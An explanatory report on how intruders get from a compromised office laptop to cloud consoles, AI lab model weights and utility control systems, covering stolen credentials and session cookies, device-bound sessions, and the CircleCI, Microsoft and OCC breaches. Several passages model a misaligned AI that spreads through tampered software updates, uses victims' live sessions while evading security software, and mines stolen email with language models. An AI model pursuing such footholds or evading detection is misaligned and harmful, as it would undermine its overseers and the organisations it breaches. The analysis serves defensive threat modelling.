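# Office computers as a way into AI labs, cloud accounts and utilities

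## What an office computer holds and where it leads

In computer security, an endpoint is a computer that a person works on, such as an office laptop or desktop. A server, such as a mail server, file store or customer database, instead answers requests from many users at once. The security company CrowdStrike describes endpoints as the places where people log in and view and edit data, and where malicious software can run. AI agents increasingly run on endpoints too, often with the same privileges as the user.

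An office laptop is worth a few hundred dollars as hardware, but while its owner is logged in, it may give access to the company's mail, contracts and program code. A few also give access to the systems on which all the others depend. Intruders have long targeted office computers for this access. It is less obvious how far they can get from there, especially when the target is closely guarded, such as the administrative controls of a cloud account, the trained models of an AI lab or the machinery of a power company.

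### Foothold, administrator rights, target

A foothold is the ability to run code on one machine inside an organisation. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of intruders' methods, lists ways of getting one, such as sending deceptive emails and exploiting weaknesses in public web servers, under "initial access". This is only the third of the catalogue's fifteen headings. Credential theft, movement to other machines and damage come under later headings. Some footholds stop working when somebody changes a password.

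Code running on a laptop normally has the permissions of the laptop's user, so it can open the files that the user can open but cannot change settings that the user cannot change. Administrator rights go further. A local administrator has full control of one machine, while an administrator of the whole organisation can create accounts, reset other people's passwords and change the settings of every machine at once. According to MITRE's *Privilege Escalation*, intruders can often enter and explore a network without special privileges but need higher permissions to achieve their goals.

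Administrator rights on an office computer are different from control of the target. A person can be the local administrator of a laptop at a power company and have no way to open a breaker. MITRE's examples of elevated access also include user accounts with access to a specific system, so an intruder who gets into the right employee's machine may not need administrator rights.

Intruders get from a foothold to a target by pivoting, which means using one compromised machine or account to reach another that an outsider could not reach. For example, a file server may refuse all connections from the internet but accept any from the office network, so an intruder can reach it from any compromised laptop in the office. According to MITRE, intruders often have to explore a network to find their target and then pivot through several systems and accounts to get to it.

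### What the intruder gains

A foothold on an employee's computer brings an intruder four things.

- Credentials, meaning anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, key or token. An example is the password for the customer database that an employee has saved in the browser.
- Email. A message from the IT department may announce that a new login system will replace the old one next month.
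- Documents, such as a spreadsheet of the company's servers with the name of the person who looks after each.
- A position inside the network. The laptop can connect to an internal database that ignores strangers.

Only credentials and network position give an intruder access. From email and documents, the intruder can learn which access is worth having and who has it. In a company with thousands of accounts, this may be harder than getting the access itself.

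### How an employee reaches company systems

When an employee opens the company's expenses application, the chain of access starts with the device. According to Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story*, no later step can be more secure than that device. However careful the later checks are, whoever controls the device can impersonate the people who use it, or steal their credentials and impersonate them later.

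The expenses application relies on an identity provider (IdP) to check the employee's password. This service checks the logins of an organisation's users and confirms their identities to other systems. *General-Purpose IdPs*, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's digital identity guidelines, divides the process into seven steps. Two happen in advance. The organisation sets up an account for the employee, tied to some means of proving identity, and makes that account available at the identity provider. The other five happen at login.

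1. The application and the identity provider begin a login transaction.
2. The employee proves their identity to the identity provider.
3. The identity provider creates an assertion, a statement that this person has logged in.
4. The assertion travels across the network to the application.
5. The application checks the assertion and opens a session for the employee.

NIST observes that many applications accept assertions from a single identity provider. This lets people use one login for all of those applications, but it also lets whoever controls the identity provider vouch for anyone to every application that trusts it.

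A careful organisation asks employees for more than a password when they sign in. Multi-factor authentication combines something the employee has, such as a phone or a small security key, with something they know or a biometric such as a fingerprint, so a stranger who has only the password can't sign in. Microsoft's *Privileged access* recommends strong forms of it for every employee because attackers increasingly bypass the weaker ones.

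NIST's *Session Management* recommends sessions over repeated logins, partly because people who must continually prove their identity look for workarounds. At login, the application issues a random secret at least 64 bits long, which the browser presents with each later request, usually as a cookie. This secret is called a session token, and a browser or program keeps it as proof of a completed login so that the user need not log in again. NIST requires that nobody between the service and the endpoint can read the token. It must still exist in some form on the endpoint, where an intruder with a foothold may be able to reach it. In the simplest design, anyone who holds the token has the access granted by the full login, including the second factor, until the token expires. Newer designs require the device to prove that it holds a secret key, so a copied token is of little use on another device.

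Once the employee has signed in to the application, two sessions are running, one at the application and one at the identity provider, and either can end without the other. If the application's session expires while the identity provider's is still active, the identity provider can issue a new assertion without asking the employee for anything. Programs that act on the employee's behalf hold access tokens, which can stay valid long after the employee has left. NIST warns applications not to treat such a token as a sign that the employee is present. A laptop may therefore still hold working access hours after its owner has gone home.

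### Three targets worth more than the laptop

A cloud console is the administrative interface that creates, changes and deletes an organisation's rented computers, data and accounts. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, it is a web application that controls all of the company's services. What a person can do there depends on the permissions they sign in with. Each AWS account begins with a "root user", and anyone with that user's credentials has, in the words of AWS, "unrestricted access to all the resources in your account", including billing information. In Microsoft's cloud, two administrator roles allow their holders to read and modify, directly or indirectly, every resource in a customer's environment. If a company keeps its business in the cloud, someone with this level of access can therefore read, change or delete nearly everything the business runs on. An administrator opens the console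 in a browser on an endpoint, through the same chain of steps as the expenses application.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run the model. They are valuable because they are expensive to produce. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. Using a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments, according to RAND. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure it had before training, but RAND thought the thief might be able to infer this from the weights. The developer's restrictions and monitoring would not apply to the stolen copy. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, told VentureBeat nine months after joining that he spent almost half his time on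 protecting the file that contains the weights.

RAND put the weights of frontier models at terabytes, and a lab can keep them on a few guarded servers, with little reason to let a copy onto anyone's laptop. The research know-how behind a model is much more scattered. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is found on developers' hard drives, in documentation and in messages between colleagues. An intruder who gets into one office computer at an AI lab may therefore find research secrets immediately, but would have to move to at least one more machine to reach the weights.

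Operational technology (OT) means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and turbines. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) lists what could go wrong: changed commands or alarm thresholds that damage equipment or endanger lives, false readings that lead operators to take the wrong action, and interference with the systems that protect costly, hard-to-replace machines.

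Operational technology (OT) used to be isolated and ran on its own hardware and software. Over time, its owners connected it to their business systems and adopted ordinary operating systems and network protocols, which removed much of that isolation. NIST recommends segmenting networks, so that access to one part does not give access to another, and using separate accounts for the control side. Where a utility has followed this advice, an office password does not give access to the control systems. An intruder will still look for exceptions, and MITRE points to devices that have access to both the office and the control environment.

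### Three employees

A hypothetical company of 400 people sells outage-planning software to electricity utilities and runs it on rented cloud computers. Its employees include a salesperson, a software engineer and a systems administrator, whose laptops look alike.

| | Salesperson | Software engineer | Systems administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Logins for email, the customer database and expenses | Logins for the code store and test systems; keys for part of the cloud account | Logins for the identity provider, the cloud console and the software that manages every laptop |
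| Email | Customers' names, prices, travel plans | Bug reports, comments on code, automatic alerts | Requests for new passwords, security warnings, notices from suppliers |
| Documents | Contracts, price lists, utilities' technical questionnaires | Source code, design notes, diagrams of the running system | Lists of machines and accounts, network plans, recovery plans |
| Network position | The office network and shared folders | The office network and the test servers | Servers and settings that other employees' machines cannot reach |

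The salesperson's laptop doesn't lead directly to any of the three targets, but it holds the names of people at a dozen utilities who are used to opening attachments from the salesperson. The engineer's laptop leads into the cloud account, and how far depends on how much access the company gave the engineer. At many companies, the engineer's laptop is no better defended than the salesperson's. Microsoft considers its basic grade of protected device good enough for general developers, and that grade lets people install their own programs and visit any website.

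An intruder would most want the administrator's accounts. Microsoft's *Secure and govern privileged access* explains that a small number of accounts manage access to most or all of an organisation's assets, because they run the identity platform, the cloud controls and the security systems. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Access Workstations* warns that, without special protection, a skilled intruder can extract the credentials of any account that has signed in on a compromised computer, and that the danger is greatest where one computer is used for both daily tasks and highly privileged work. Microsoft advises administrators to do their privileged work on a second computer with no email and almost no web access. If an administrator does this, an intruder on the everyday laptop can read the email and documents there but does not gain access to the administrative consoles.

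The same jobs give access to different systems at other organizations. An engineer at an AI lab may have permission to run programs on the servers that hold the model weights. An administrator at a utility may look after the few machines that connect the office network to the control network.

### Many footholds at once

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. If such a system could tamper with the updates of a widely used office program, the AI's code would soon run on every machine that took the update, perhaps many thousands in hundreds of organisations. This is because customers' computers accept updates as legitimate and install them automatically. MITRE lists manipulation of a program's update mechanism among the known ways of getting a foothold, and human intruders used it against the customers of the software maker SolarWinds in 2020.

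At that point the AI would have a very large number of footholds, most of them on machines like the salesperson's. Their usefulness depends on what those machines can reach. The key measure is the conversion rate, which is the share of the footholds an intruder tries to exploit that lead to control of the more valuable target. A low rate might be enough if there are many footholds and each attempt takes little effort, but not if the best-guarded organisations have disconnected their office machines from what they most want to protect, or if failed attempts reveal the intruder.

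Only a few of a company's computers may lead directly to its most sensitive systems. Microsoft's *Protecting high risk environments with secure admin workstations* reports that the company had about 35,000 secure administrator computers in use, a group that excludes ordinary office laptops. Between 30 and 40 of them, roughly one in a thousand, were used to reach what Microsoft calls its high-risk environments, so an intruder on any other machine would have to move through other systems to get there.

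## Stolen passwords and live login sessions

An intruder on an office laptop may be able to use credentials from it to log in to a better-guarded system. A work computer usually holds several kinds of credentials, which differ in how much access they give, how long they last and whether they still work after being copied to another computer.

Saved passwords are the most familiar kind of stolen login. If a salesperson lets the browser remember the password for the customer database, a thief who copies it can try it from anywhere, though the login will fail if the database also requires a code from the salesperson's phone. Some passwords open more than one account because people reuse them. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) reports that 6% of accounts in Active Directory, the Microsoft system in which many companies keep their staff accounts,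 have reused passwords.

A session token gives access to one application, or to many if it is for the identity provider. It lasts as long as the session, which may be an hour or several weeks.

Developer keys are strings of characters that let one program log in to another. An engineer may keep some on a laptop so that test programs can reach the cloud account at night, when nobody is there to approve the login on a phone. NIST calls the common types "notorious for granting overly broad access". They also tend to stay valid for a long time. In SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (2026), a survey by a security training organisation, 92% of organisations did not replace the credentials of their programs and machines every 90 days. A key can keep working for months even after it has leaked in public. ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) gives a median of 94 days for developers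 to deal with secrets exposed on the code-sharing site GitHub.

A certificate is an electronic document that ties a name to a cryptographic key. Its holder proves ownership with a matching private key. A certificate expires on a fixed date, and changing the holder's password doesn't affect it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of cases investigated by Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, reports that attackers exploited badly configured certificate services to create administrator accounts that survived password changes.

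| | What it opens | How long it lasts | Does a copy work on another device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved password | One account, or several if the owner reuses it | Until someone changes it | Yes, unless the service wants a second factor |
| Session token | One application, or many if it comes from the identity provider | Until it expires or someone ends the session | Yes, unless the service ties it to the device |
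| Developer key | Whatever the program may do, often more than it needs | Often until someone revokes it | Usually, unless the service accepts only certain network addresses |
| Certificate | The systems that accept it, such as the office network | Until a fixed date, unless someone revokes it earlier | Only if the thief can also copy the private key |

### Why a stolen session gets past the second factor

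An application normally requires the second factor only at login. After that, the browser sends a session token with each request, and the application accepts the token as proof that the user has already logged in with both factors. A thief who sends the same token from another browser can therefore use the session without the password or the second factor.

Engineers call this a bearer token, because the service accepts it from whoever holds it. Rubery, a Google engineer, says that cookies on their own can only work this way, and that on desktop computers a malicious program can generally reach anything the browser can. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, says that a long-lived token has considerable resale value if a thief can move it to another machine.

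Changing the password may not stop a thief who has a live session, because the thief doesn't need to log in again. Some services close all of a user's sessions when the password changes, but others don't. Even if a service closes its own sessions, the identity provider's session may stay open. SpyCloud therefore advises companies that find this kind of malware to deal with everything it took, including cookies and tokens.

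### CircleCI

The clearest public account of a stolen session comes from CircleCI (2023), which automatically builds and tests other companies' software. Customers store keys with CircleCI so that its machines can fetch their code and connect to their other services.

Malware got onto a CircleCI engineer's laptop on 16 December 2022. It stole the cookie for a session that the engineer had already logged in to with two-factor authentication, and the intruder used the cookie to pose as the engineer from another location. Because the engineer's regular duties included creating access tokens for production (the live systems that serve customers), the intruder could also get into some of those systems. CircleCI later found signs that the intruder was looking around on 19 December. On 22 December, the intruder copied data out of several databases, including customers' keys, tokens and environment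 variables (settings that programs read when they run, often including passwords). CircleCI kept this data encrypted on disk, but the intruder also extracted encryption keys from a running program.

The first warning came on 29 December, a week after the theft, when a customer noticed suspicious activity involving its GitHub account. CircleCI did not work out how the intruder had got in, and how far, until 4 January. Its antivirus software had missed the malware on the laptop. The intruder's activity probably did not stand out either, because it came through the valid session of someone whose job was to work in production. CircleCI set up alerts for that behaviour only afterwards.

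On 4 January CircleCI cut off the engineer's account and, two hours later, nearly every other employee's access to production. It had started replacing customers' GitHub tokens on 31 December and finished on 7 January, and it sent customers warnings about their AWS keys until 12 January. CircleCI could not tell whether the intruder had used the stolen keys elsewhere, because the traces would be in other companies' systems. Fewer than five customers had reported such intrusions when it published its report on the incident.

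The intruder used one engineer's ordinary permissions to reach the production systems, which held the keys to other companies' systems, and does not seem to have needed an administrator's account. A salesperson's session at the same company would presumably have been much less useful.

### How often intrusions start with stolen credentials

CircleCI's engineer was an unusually valuable target, so the case gives little idea of how often this kind of theft works. Annual counts of incidents help somewhat. The largest, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, supplied by almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Among the 19,905 breaches that did not come from employees' mistakes or misuse, attackers got in by abusing credentials in 13% and by exploiting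 software weaknesses in 31%. Credentials had ranked first in every earlier edition of the 19-year-old report, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

Part of the fall comes from a change in how Verizon classifies breaches. Orlando (2026), in *What the Verizon DBIR tells us about how breaches happen in 2026*, explains that the company now counts pretexting separately. In pretexting, someone wins an employee's trust with an invented story, often over the phone. Without the change, the figure for credentials would have been 16%, still down from 22% the year before.

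Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) has a lower figure, with stolen credentials the starting point in 9% of the firm's 2025 investigations, down from 16% in 2024. Among intrusions into cloud systems, the share was 16%. Mandiant's category covers passwords that intruders got from malware, leaked databases or criminal forums, and it typically includes cases in which the earliest trace of the intruder is a successful login. The SANS Institute cautions that such evidence can indicate, but does not prove, that an intruder already knew the credentials.

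Both samples consist only of intrusions that somebody noticed, and Mandiant's 500,000 hours of casework come from organisations that hired Mandiant. Since neither sample includes stolen passwords that never led to an intrusion, we can't use them to calculate what share of stolen passwords do.

Orlando reports that Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39% of breaches, three times the share that began with it. Evidently, many intruders who get in by another route go on to use somebody's login.

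### How many infected machines hold company logins

Infostealers are malicious programs that copy the passwords and cookies on a machine and send them to a criminal. The data stolen from one machine is called a log, and criminals trade logs in bulk. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 7.4 million infected machines in the first half of 2026.

Most infected machines do not appear to belong to companies. In the logs behind Verizon's *2025 DBIR Executive Summary* (2025), analysts could identify 30% of the machines as enterprise-licensed. But of the machines that held company logins, 46% were not managed by an employer and held both personal and work credentials, so a company can lose a password from an employee's home computer even if it secures every laptop it owns.

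Flare, a company that monitors criminal markets, found logins to companies' identity providers in about 6% of infections in early 2024 and nearly 14% by late 2025. It also found 1.17 million logs with both company credentials and session cookies. eSecurityPlanet's *Flare Report* puts Flare's 2025 collection at 18.7 million logs, so about one in sixteen would have contained both. Another monitoring company, Recorded Future, found session cookies alongside 31% of the credentials that malware stole in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Credential theft compounded in 2025 says new data from Recorded Future*.

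These companies sell protection against infostealers, and some of the cookies they count will have expired before anyone could use them. The figures also come from infections among the general public. An intruder who got in through an office program's update would reach mostly work computers and should find company logins on far more than one in seven of them.

It is harder to establish whether stolen logins lead to serious attacks. SpyCloud, which also sells monitoring of stolen credentials, reports from Verizon's data that 73% of ransomware victims had an infostealer infection or a credential leak in the year before the attack, half of them in the last 95 days. Orlando sees the theft as a cause of the ransomware. But in the same data, small organisations had a median of seven leaks a year and larger ones twenty. Seven leaks spread evenly over a year would come 52 days apart, so many victims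 would have had one in the 95 days before an attack even if the two were unrelated.

Prices on criminal markets are a rough guide to what access is worth. SpyCloud reports prices of about $700 for access through an ordinary account and $1,300 through an administrator's. The gap would presumably be wider if buyers thought it very hard to get from ordinary to administrator access. But these prices are for organisations whose access ends up on criminal markets, so they are little guide to a closely guarded AI lab or power company.

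### Sessions that work on only one device

A cookie is only text, so it is easy to copy. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, argue that no software can reliably prevent the copying once capable malware is on the machine. The design they describe, which Google developed with Microsoft, makes a stolen cookie expire quickly instead of trying to prevent the theft.

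1. At login, the browser has the computer's security chip create a pair of keys. The private key cannot leave the chip, and the website keeps the public one.
2. The website issues a cookie with a short life.
3. When the cookie runs out, the website issues a new one only if the browser proves that it can still use the private key.

A thief on another computer can use the copied cookie until it expires, but cannot renew it. That limit would have hindered CircleCI's intruder, who used the engineer's session from a remote location.

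Chrome made the system available on Windows in April 2026, with Macs to follow. According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), it has been on by default for Google accounts since late May, and company administrators cannot turn it off. Ackerman and colleagues report "a significant reduction in session theft" in sessions that used an early version, but give no figure.

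Other websites have to add the system themselves. For now, the session at the identity provider may be bound to the laptop while the expenses application, which relies on that provider, still uses an ordinary cookie. Ackerman and colleagues list tying both sessions to the same key as future work. Some computers have no suitable chip, and when binding fails, Chrome can fall back on a long-lived cookie if the website still keeps one, according to Google's *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*. In *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials*, Helme describes two setup mistakes that turned bound sessions back into ordinary ones while everything seemed to be working.

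This protection covers browser cookies, so developer keys need a different one. NIST points to a standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which applies the same idea to programs by requiring whoever presents a token to prove they also have a key. NIST expects it to prevent many kinds of token theft, for both people and software.

### Short lifetimes and hardware keys

A simpler remedy is to make every token expire quickly. A cookie that lasts fifteen minutes is of little use to a criminal who hopes to sell it next week, but it may be enough for an intruder who is ready to use it at once, and criminal groups have become faster. Kutscher reports that the median time between one group's first access and the handover to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, partly because the first group now installs the second group's tools in advance.

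An intruder can also use short-lived access to get longer-lived access. CircleCI's intruder started with a session and used the engineer's permissions to reach stored keys, many of which would have kept working after the session ended. Making sessions expire therefore does not help much unless the permissions and keys behind them expire too. CircleCI's plans after the theft included making permissions more temporary and replacing keys more often.

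Hardware keys protect against theft at the login page. The employee plugs in or taps a small device, which signs a one-time challenge for the genuine website but gives a fake login page nothing that works on the real one. The FIDO Alliance observes that as this kind of login makes phishing less effective, criminals turn to stealing tokens. Once the employee has logged in, the key no longer helps, and malware can copy the session as easily as any other. A hardware key would have made no difference at CircleCI, where the malware stole a session that already existed.

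Requiring employees to authenticate again before risky actions can help. CircleCI added such checks for employees who kept their access to production. Someone with a stolen session could then read an engineer's ordinary pages but would have to pass another check to reach production systems.

### An intruder on the victim's own machine

All of these measures work best against a thief who has moved a stolen credential to another computer. An intruder who stays on the laptop has the right device, the right network address and a security chip that responds to requests from that laptop. If a token expires, the browser renews it. W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials*, the draft web standard, explicitly excludes preventing this kind of temporary access from its aims.

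The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the draft, still expects some benefit because malware that has to act on the victim's machine is easier to detect, but detection depends on that machine's defences. CircleCI's antivirus software did not detect the malware that stole the engineer's session, and SpyCloud found that 40% of the infostealer infections in its 2025 data were on machines with security software installed.

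A required fresh touch of a hardware key is harder to get around, because software cannot press a physical button. But an intruder can wait for the employee to press it for legitimate work and then use the resulting session. Microsoft advises administrators to use a second computer for privileged work. This avoids the problem if they never open the cloud console on their everyday laptop, because an intruder there would have no console session to use.

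A misaligned AI that spread through software updates would be in this position from the start, with its code already running on every affected laptop. Device binding would stop the AI from collecting ten thousand employees' sessions and using them all from one place, but the AI could still use each session on the employee's own laptop. It could do so only while the laptop was switched on and the session was valid, and it would have to keep its code running there without the security software detecting it.

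## What an intruder learns from email and documents

An intruder on an employee's laptop can often read years of email, as well as shared folders that the employee joined for some project and never left. The intruder can use the secrets in this material, learn about people and systems from it, and write to people as someone they trust.

People put passwords, keys and login links into messages and files, and anyone who finds one can try it on the system it opens. Suppose an engineer at the hypothetical outage-planning company once emailed the administrator a key to the cloud account so the administrator could fix a fault. If the key still works, an intruder on either person's laptop can get into the cloud account without going through any other machine.

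Knowledge of people and systems makes an intruder's next step easier. The salesperson's email may show that one administrator approves every new account and that an outside firm looks after the backups. The intruder can then go after one laptop instead of searching through 400.

Standing is the ability to write convincingly as a trusted colleague or supplier. An intruder in the salesperson's mailbox can answer a real question from a planner at a utility, in the same email thread and from the salesperson's address, and attach a file. If the planner opens it, the intruder may gain a foothold at the utility, which passwords stolen from the software company would not provide. Criminals already exploit this kind of trust for money by sending false payment instructions from compromised business email accounts. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks,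 describes this as a growing problem in its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026).

Defenders can change a stolen password and take back a mailbox, but they cannot make an intruder forget what was in it.

### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had been reading its corporate email. The US and UK governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. According to Microsoft (2024), the group began in late November 2023 by trying common passwords and got into an account in an old test environment that ran no live services.

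That account should have been of little use to an intruder. In guidance for other defenders, Microsoft (2024) explained that the account had no multi-factor authentication and that an old test application still had elevated access to the company's corporate systems. The intruders took over the application and used it to get into employees' mailboxes. Microsoft added that its current rules would require multi-factor authentication if the same team set up the test environment today. Microsoft's description of the break-in does not involve an employee's laptop. A laptop would normally have given the intruders one person's mail rather than many people's, but the stolen messages would have been equally useful to them.

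The intruders got into a very small percentage of Microsoft's mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. They copied some emails and attached documents, and at first they were looking for information about their own group, Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft's security team detected them on 12 January. According to the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024), their access to the mail ended on about 13 January. When Microsoft announced the intrusion on 19 January, it had no evidence that the group had reached customers' environments, live systems, source code or AI systems.

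Seven weeks later, on 8 March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen mail to get into other systems, or trying to, and had reached some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. The group was trying out secrets of different types, some of which customers had shared with Microsoft by email. Microsoft was warning those customers as it found their secrets in the stolen messages. It had found no evidence that the group had compromised any customer-facing system that Microsoft hosted. Fortune (2024) reported that a company spokesman would not describe the source code or what the intruders could now do with it.

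Microsoft shut the intruders out of the mailboxes about a day after noticing them, but they were still using information from the mail eight weeks later. In its amended filing, the company warned that further unauthorised access might occur. The secrets in the mail evidently did not open everything the group wanted, because it also stepped up its attacks by other means. Microsoft reported that some of these, such as password guessing, rose as much as tenfold in February. Microsoft's posts do not include the number of secrets in the mail or the share that worked.

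### What the US government made its agencies do

The stolen mail included correspondence between Microsoft and US government agencies. On 11 April 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) published an emergency directive on the theft, *ED 24-02*, and warned that organisations outside government might also be affected. *ED 24-02* calls the loss of the correspondence "a grave and unacceptable risk" and orders the affected civilian agencies to act.

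- An agency that learned of an exposed password, key or token had to deal with it immediately. By 30 April it also had to reset credentials in the associated applications, switch off applications it no longer used, and check its login records for misuse.
- Every affected agency had to identify the full content of its correspondence with the compromised Microsoft accounts and analyse what the loss meant for its security, also by 30 April.
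- Agencies had to report their progress on 8 April and 1 May, then weekly until they had dealt with the exposed credentials.

Microsoft agreed to tell agencies which of their stolen emails contained secrets such as passwords. CISA's directive still required agencies with no known secrets in their stolen emails to go through all of them. This was partly to catch secrets that Microsoft had missed, since the directive tells agencies what to do if they find any. But CISA also asked for an analysis of the whole correspondence, which makes sense only if messages without passwords can help an intruder too.

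CISA closed the directive and nine others in January 2026 (Smith, 2026, *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives*). According to HSToday, CISA concluded that the directive had achieved its objectives and that changes in practice had made it obsolete. Agencies can finish replacing credentials, but the SVR presumably still has the mail.

### A bank regulator's mail

The intruders in the OCC's email had much more time. They got in through a service account (one used by a program rather than a person) with administrator privileges. On 11 February 2025, a Microsoft security team told the agency about unusual activity between the account and employees' mailboxes, according to the agency's letter to bank chief executives (OCC, 2025). The OCC confirmed the intrusion and disabled the account the next day.

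The OCC's public notices give no totals. *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025) reports totals from two people familiar with the matter and a draft of the agency's letter to Congress. The intruders had access to about 103 people's mail and roughly 150,000 messages, going back about 21 months, to May 2023. The mailboxes included those of senior deputy comptrollers and supervisors of international banking.

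The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2025) says that an outside security service found no advanced intruders in the agency's own network in March 2024. By then, an intruder had been able to read the agency's email for about ten months, but the assessment covered only the computers on the agency's premises, and the email was in Microsoft's cloud.

Mandiant and CrowdStrike investigated and found no sign that the intruders had moved from the email system to any other OCC system. The OCC still classified the breach as a major incident because of what the emails contained. On 8 April, it announced that they included highly sensitive information about the financial condition of the banks it supervises (OCC, 2025).

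Banking Dive reported that JPMorgan Chase, BNY and Bank of America responded to the breach by pausing or limiting what they sent to the OCC electronically. Citi continued sending information electronically because it did not usually email classified information to the agency. Finextra described fears that someone could use the stolen material for extortion or targeted attacks on banks.

### A mailbox with no secrets in it

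Suppose the outage-planning company removes every password, key and login link from its email and prevents anyone from sending new ones. An intruder on the salesperson's laptop wants to reach the cloud console, and five of the 400 employees have accounts that can control it.

An intruder who knew nothing about the staff and broke into colleagues' machines in random order would need about 67 attempts on average to reach one of the five employees who run the cloud account. If the defenders had a 2% chance of noticing each attempt, an intruder who made 67 would go unnoticed only about a quarter of the time. But if an email in the salesperson's mailbox named one of the five, the intruder would need only one attempt and would have a 98% chance of going unnoticed.

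These invented numbers overstate the value of stolen email, because nobody would search at random. Job titles on a networking site might narrow the 400 people down to 20, including all five, and the average would then fall to three or four attempts. The email would still help, but much less. It would reveal things outsiders can't look up, such as which old system nobody has switched off. Microsoft's forgotten test application was a weakness of that kind, although the intruders found it without stolen email, as far as Microsoft's account shows.

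Reading the email only saves the intruder the work of finding the right employees. If all five do their console work on separate, well-protected computers, getting into the console is as hard as before.

Some documents also describe weak points in the protection itself. In June 2025, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA, 2025) and three other trade groups wrote to the US Treasury Secretary about the OCC breach and asked regulators to stop making banks send certain material by email or through online portals. This material includes details of specific weaknesses in a bank's controls and the results of penetration tests, in which a bank pays specialists to try to break in. A penetration test report shows which attacks worked, even if it contains no working passwords. It becomes less useful to an intruder over time because the bank may have fixed the faults. Engineering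 documents at a utility and research notes at an AI lab can also be worth stealing even if they contain no passwords.

The OCC breach comes fairly close to the thought experiment, since the agency's notices do not mention any credentials in the stolen mail and its investigators found no further intrusion into its systems. The banks were worried about the information in the messages. It is hard to say how much damage the breach did. In its first public notice, in February 2025, the OCC reported no indication of any effect on the financial sector, but it had barely begun to read the messages. A bank that suffers an intrusion a year later will also find it difficult to tell whether the intruder had read its examination file.

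An intruder who can send from a mailbox can borrow its owner's credibility, even if the mailbox holds no secrets. SIFMA reports that bank staff received an average of 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it, so one more from an examiner's real address would hardly have stood out. SIFMA also complains that some examiners kept asking banks for sensitive data through the usual channels while headquarters was still dealing with the breach. Microsoft and the OCC describe intruders who read and copied mail, but mention none who sent any. Sending mail is riskier, since the real owner may see the reply or the recipient may phone to check.

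### Reading 150,000 emails

Most office email is useless to an intruder. It consists largely of meeting invitations, automatic notices and thank-you messages. At one minute per message, one person would need 2,500 hours, more than a working year, to read the OCC's 150,000 emails, and many of the facts in them would be out of date by the end.

The OCC had this problem itself. It began analysing the messages as soon as it confirmed the intrusion, using its own data scientists and outside firms. Two months later it was still working out what the messages contained. It also used a legal discovery tool, according to SIFMA. Lawyers use such software to sort large collections of documents.

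A language model can read the messages cheaply. If a message and its attachments average 1,000 tokens, a model could read all 150,000 messages for under $750 at the price RAND gave in 2024, less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Long attachments would raise the cost, but even ten times that amount would be trivial for an intelligence service and affordable for a criminal group.

A language model helps an intruder least with finding secrets such as passwords and keys. These often have a recognisable form or stand next to a telltale word, so ordinary search software has long been able to find many of them, though a model can add those that somebody describes in words. A model helps more with gathering knowledge, because the useful facts are usually spread across messages that look dull one at a time. For example, one email mentions that a supplier maintains a certain server, another gives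 the name of the supplier's engineer, and a third, sent four months later, contains a complaint that the old server is still running. A person who skims for keywords will probably miss the connection, but a model that reads everything has a much better chance of making it.

Machine reading also makes it easier to exploit the trust that contacts place in a mailbox's owner. To write convincingly as the salesperson, an intruder has to know how the salesperson addresses each customer and what they last discussed. A model can learn this from the sent messages in minutes, for every customer at once. The OCC's report of June 2026 lists automated reconnaissance and targeted social engineering (tricking selected people) among the things AI makes possible for attackers. Its account a year earlier of how attackers use AI covered phishing, cloned voices and new malware, but did not mention reconnaissance.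 The change reflects what the agency worries about and does not measure how often attackers use AI to read stolen mail.

A model that reads stolen office email can draw false conclusions from it, because the mail is full of plans that nobody carried out and systems that have since closed. Each false conclusion the intruder acts on leads to a failed attempt that somebody may notice. The intruder also has to get into the mailboxes first, and unusual mailbox access exposed the intruders in both the Microsoft and the OCC cases, though at the OCC this took 21 months.

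A company can use the same models to search its own mail for secrets and remove them before a theft, or to find out within days what a thief took. But defenders need a more complete search than intruders do. The OCC had to establish what had leaked about every bank, and an omission could leave a bank unwarned, while an intruder can miss nine useful facts out of ten and still profit from the tenth. Keeping less in the mail is a more dependable defence. The trade groups proposed that banks keep sensitive documents on their own systems, where examiners could view them with limits on downloading, copying and printing.

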